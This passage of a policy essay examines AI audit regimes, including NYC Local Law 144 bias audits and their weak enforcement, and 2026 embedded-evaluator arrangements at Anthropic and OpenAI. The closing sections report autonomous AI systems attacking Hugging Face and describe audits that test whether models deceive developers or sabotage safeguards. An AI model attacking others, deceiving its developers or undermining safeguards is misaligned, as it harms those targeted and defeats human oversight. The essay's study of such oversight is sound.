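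The other two footnotes cite *Change From the Outside* (2022), which Buolamwini wrote with Raji and Costanza-Chock. In one, Goodman uses the paper to show the range of things an audit can examine, from accuracy and bias to working conditions and energy use. In the other, Goodman calls it "leading commentary" on audit standards and cites its advice to treat standards as guidelines and to cover a company's processes as well as its results. This second citation is the clearest sign that people close to the League influenced the report's reasoning, though Goodman adds that companies must follow guidelines only if separate legal requirements compel them to.

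Besides the work in these three footnotes, Goodman cites *Outsider Oversight*, of which Raji was the lead author, at least four times, including for its support of training and accreditation for auditors. Raji also co-wrote the field study, but *Outsider Oversight* was not a League publication, so these citations are not evidence of the League's influence.

Agreement between the League and the NTIA is weak evidence that the League influenced the recommendations. Many others asked for similar things, so the NTIA could have made nearly the same recommendations without the League's comment. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2023) recommended specific compulsory disclosures, and Oduro and colleagues also wanted compulsory documentation. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group, another commenter, asked for a registry of audit reports and a government role in credentialing auditors.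 The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy countries, was already working on a database of AI incidents.

The NTIA had cited the field study in its request for comment, so its staff knew the research before the League submitted its comment. The League's work probably influenced the questions in that request more than the NTIA's recommendations. Someone at the NTIA read the comment, and it may have strengthened a view that staff already held, but there is no evidence that it changed a recommendation.

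### Reception and legal force

Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation criticised the report, preferring flexible voluntary frameworks and more engineers to compulsory audits. Omaar's point about flexibility is a good one, because international standards usually take about three years to get from first proposal to publication, as Goodman acknowledges, and AI products change much faster than that. Requiring auditors to publish their methods is a reasonable stopgap, but it would make audits harder to compare. The point about staffing is less convincing, because more engineers would help only if someone asked them to look for problems. Engineers at three companies had put face analysis products on sale that failed on about a fifth to a third of darker-skinned women, and it took outside researchers to publish the fact.

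Goodman had already addressed the broader worry that rules hold back innovation, citing the AI researcher Rumman Chowdhury, who told Congress that governance is like brakes that let people drive faster. The analogy is nice, but it isn't evidence about what audits would cost or prevent.

The NTIA's eight recommendations had no immediate effect on any company, because the agency could not turn them into rules, and none had a deadline. Some other agencies already had the authority to require evaluations, but others might have needed new powers from Congress. Congress would also have had to fund the proposed research resources. The White House could move fastest on contracting, since the government can set conditions on what it buys and the White House's Office of Management and Budget had already drafted guidance on how agencies should use AI.

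## How audit requirements have worked since 2023

New York City began enforcing a compulsory audit law while the NTIA was still working through its comments. The city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and it applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" in hiring or promotion. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, enforcement began on 5 July 2023, and an employer using such a tool needs a bias audit from the past year, public information about that audit, and notices to the candidates or employees concerned.

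### What New York City requires

The law covers software that gives people a score, classification or recommendation, but only if the result substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the result alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached another way. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one of several equally weighted factors can conclude that the law doesn't apply.

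The rules also require independence, which excludes any auditor who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, who works for the employer or vendor during the audit, or who has a financial stake in either. The pymetrics study would have failed this test because company employees co-wrote it. But the client can still choose and pay the auditor, so most of these audits are second-party audits in the League's terms. AI Audits USA, a website about these audits, cites a 2025 academic study which found that Holistic AI and DCI Consulting each produced about 20% of the published reports and BABL AI about 16%. The League had worried that accreditation would shut out smaller auditors, but this market became concentrated without accreditation.

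The core of the audit is a simple calculation. The auditor works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its members whom the tool passes, and divides it by the rate of the group that did best. The result is the impact ratio. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. The rules require ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Here are the combined figures for the hypothetical pool of 400 job applicants from earlier:

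| Group | Applicants | Passed | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.67 |
| Black men | 100 | 60 | 60% | 1.00 |
| White women | 100 | 60 | 60% | 1.00 |
| White men | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.67 |

The separate ratios for sex and race are all 1.00, so the disparity appears only in the combined ratios. The city's law requires this combined analysis, which Gender Shades also used.

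The employer must post a summary with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, and the rates and ratios. Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio. AI Audits USA flags anything below 0.80, but that threshold, the "four-fifths rule", comes from federal guidelines on employment discrimination. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, the law also doesn't require an employer to take any particular action based on the results. An employer could post a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the software, although someone might then sue under ordinary discrimination law.

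A good ratio can also hide problems. Software that chose applicants at random would be useless, but its ratio would be close to 1.00 in a large pool. An employer can rely on an audit that pools data from several of the vendor's clients, as long as it contributed its own data. Suppose the software passes 30 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men at one firm, a ratio of 0.50. At the vendor's other clients, it passes 540 of 900 women and 540 of 900 men. The pooled rates are 57% and 60%, so the published ratio is 0.95.

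The rules also leave auditors a good deal of discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that an audit may exclude some historical data, such as particular periods, if it discloses this. The auditor largely decides how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) raise problems with the reliability of the data and with which demographic groups the audits include. They work for Eticas, which built software to automate these audits, so they have a commercial interest in the subject but also know the calculations well.

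### Few audits to read

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers and recorded what a job applicant would experience doing the same. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

The researchers could not tell whether the employers with no audit report were breaking the law. These employers might not use such software, might have decided that their software falls outside the definition, or might be ignoring the law. The researchers called this uncertainty "null compliance". Nearly all the audits they found reported impact ratios above 0.8. Perhaps most of the tools were fair by this measure, but employers with bad results also had a reason to decide that the law did not cover them, so the published audits are a poor sample of hiring software in general.

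The notices and audits did little for applicants even when employers posted them. Consumer Reports took part in the study, and its account, *New Research*, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use these documents.

In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCWP had examined 32 companies and flagged one compliance problem. DiNapoli's auditors examined the same companies and identified at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance, AI Audits USA reports. Those instances may not all be violations, since the auditors faced the same vague definition as everyone else.

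Complaints were also a poor source of cases. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a compliance article for businesses, reports that DCWP received only two in the whole period, and that staff on the city's information line correctly routed only three of the auditors' 12 test calls. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, DCWP had particular trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. The department relied partly on applicants to report violations, but applicants relied on employers to tell them about the software, so an employer that told nobody was fairly unlikely to be caught.

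DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit found enforcement to be "ineffective" and warns the firm's clients to expect a stricter approach. DCWP agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations.

### Would the League's proposals have worked better?

Local Law 144 is weaker than what the League wanted, so its poor record does not refute the League's case for audits. The biggest difference is probably that the law requires only employers and employment agencies to get an audit and leaves it optional for vendors, while the League wanted both vendors and operators audited. If vendors had their own duty, it would apply regardless of how much weight each client gave the scores, and much less would depend on how employers interpret "substantially assist".

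The League also wanted regulators to be able to make companies act on what auditors found. In New York, a regulator could then have ordered the vendor with the 0.67 ratio to fix its software. The standard channel the League proposed for reporting harm would presumably also have handled more calls correctly than the three in twelve handled correctly in New York.

Notice is a harder case for the League because New York's law already required it. Employers must tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it and explain how to ask for a different selection process, though they need not offer one. *Null Compliance* found that hardly any of the employers it studied had posted a notice. The League wanted auditors to check that notices work, but this can't help when an employer never hires an auditor.

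None of the League's six proposals clearly solves the problem of silent employers. PricewaterhouseCoopers' milder suggestion to the NTIA, that companies either disclose an audit or state that they had none, might have helped more. If every large employer in the city had to declare whether it used hiring software and why it thought the law did or didn't apply, silence would itself be a violation, which DCWP could find by checking a list. The League's proposals also depend on a regulator with enough staff and skill to look for offenders, which New York City evidently lacked.

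### Federal and state policy after January 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed a replacement aimed at removing barriers to American leadership in AI. It required officials to review what agencies had done under the old order and to suspend or rescind anything that conflicted with that aim. The NTIA's recommendations were never legally binding, but they had been written as a follow-on to the revoked order.

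No agency appears to have turned the central recommendation, independent evaluation of high-risk AI systems, into a general rule for companies. The government came closest with rules for its own systems. In March 2024, a day after the NTIA published its report, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to have AI that affected people's rights or safety evaluated by staff who had not developed it. The Trump administration replaced this guidance in April 2025 but kept much of it, including requirements that agencies test AI for "high-impact" uses before deploying it, assess its effects and give people a way to appeal. The appeal requirement goes further than Local Law 144, but it doesn't cover people rejected by private employers.

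States have mostly relied on tools other than independent audits. Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act, for example, require employers to give notice of AI in employment decisions and prohibit its discriminatory use. They took effect on 1 January 2026 and are described in a briefing by the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-oriented legal group. A rejected applicant has a legal claim if she can show discrimination, but she may have no audit to help her prove it.

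Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, covered more of the League's list than any of these. It entitled people to notice, reasons for an adverse decision, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, with human review where feasible. But companies could assess their own systems, which the League's supporters had complained about in the 2022 federal privacy bill. In August 2025 legislators postponed the law's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

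### The audits that AI companies accepted in 2026

Outside scrutiny returned to federal policy in 2026, this time because of fear that AI systems would act beyond their developers' control. After OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose voluntary commitments included outside auditing.

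The accord had no dates until 3 December, when SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed deadlines with the White House. The White House said the companies will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for controlling their models, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, since, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, there is no date by which the auditors must finish.

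Two of the six had already given evaluators access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

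In every case the company chose its evaluators. Anthropic says they should have relevant expertise, hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. It has compared the arrangement to resident bank examiners, but a bank can't pick its examiners or ask them to leave. A month before the announcement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would have no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

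Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, accepts no payment from OpenAI for its six-week pilot, so it doesn't face the pressure Cathy O'Neil described, where a client simply hires someone else. But a company can have leverage over an auditor in other ways. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the individual staff and decides whether they get any further access they request. Transluce also hopes to carry out a deeper assessment in early 2027, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. It is hard to place in the League's categories because it has an agreement with the owner but isn't a paid contractor. Goodfire is easier to place, since OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

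These agreements restrict publication less than the confidentiality that auditors complained about in the League's survey. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions within set categories and decides what falls into them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The effect was already visible in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could tell readers about the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, unlike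 HireVue's critics, but they still can't check the conclusions.

OpenAI's terms are stricter. Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo Research, which has six people at OpenAI for four months, can't report what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the evaluators can publicly explain the limits on their work. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like", and several researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). One of them, Sydney Von Arx, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI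 replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In 2021, auditors told the League much the same about the lack of standards.

Affected people have no role in the terms that Transluce and Apollo describe. This is partly because the audits test whether a model deceives its developers or sabotages their safeguards, which could affect almost anyone, and it isn't obvious who should represent them. Hugging Face comes closest to an exception, since it has suffered an attack by AI systems and is in early discussions with Anthropic about evaluation work. But it is a technology company with its own experts, and the League had in mind people such as job applicants. An applicant whom hiring software rejects gains nothing directly from these audits, because they examine the developer's models and safeguards, not how the employer uses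 the models.

A bad finding would lead mainly to publicity and internal review. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access and redactions. That is better than reporting to the team whose work is under review, but Transluce does not describe any duty for OpenAI to fix a problem or delay a model. Publicity has already had some effect. NPR reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic raised concern among researchers and prompted calls for new regulation, even though most of the key evidence was missing.

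Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Public funding would make evaluators less dependent on the companies they examine, but a company could still shut them out unless the law gave them a right to stay.
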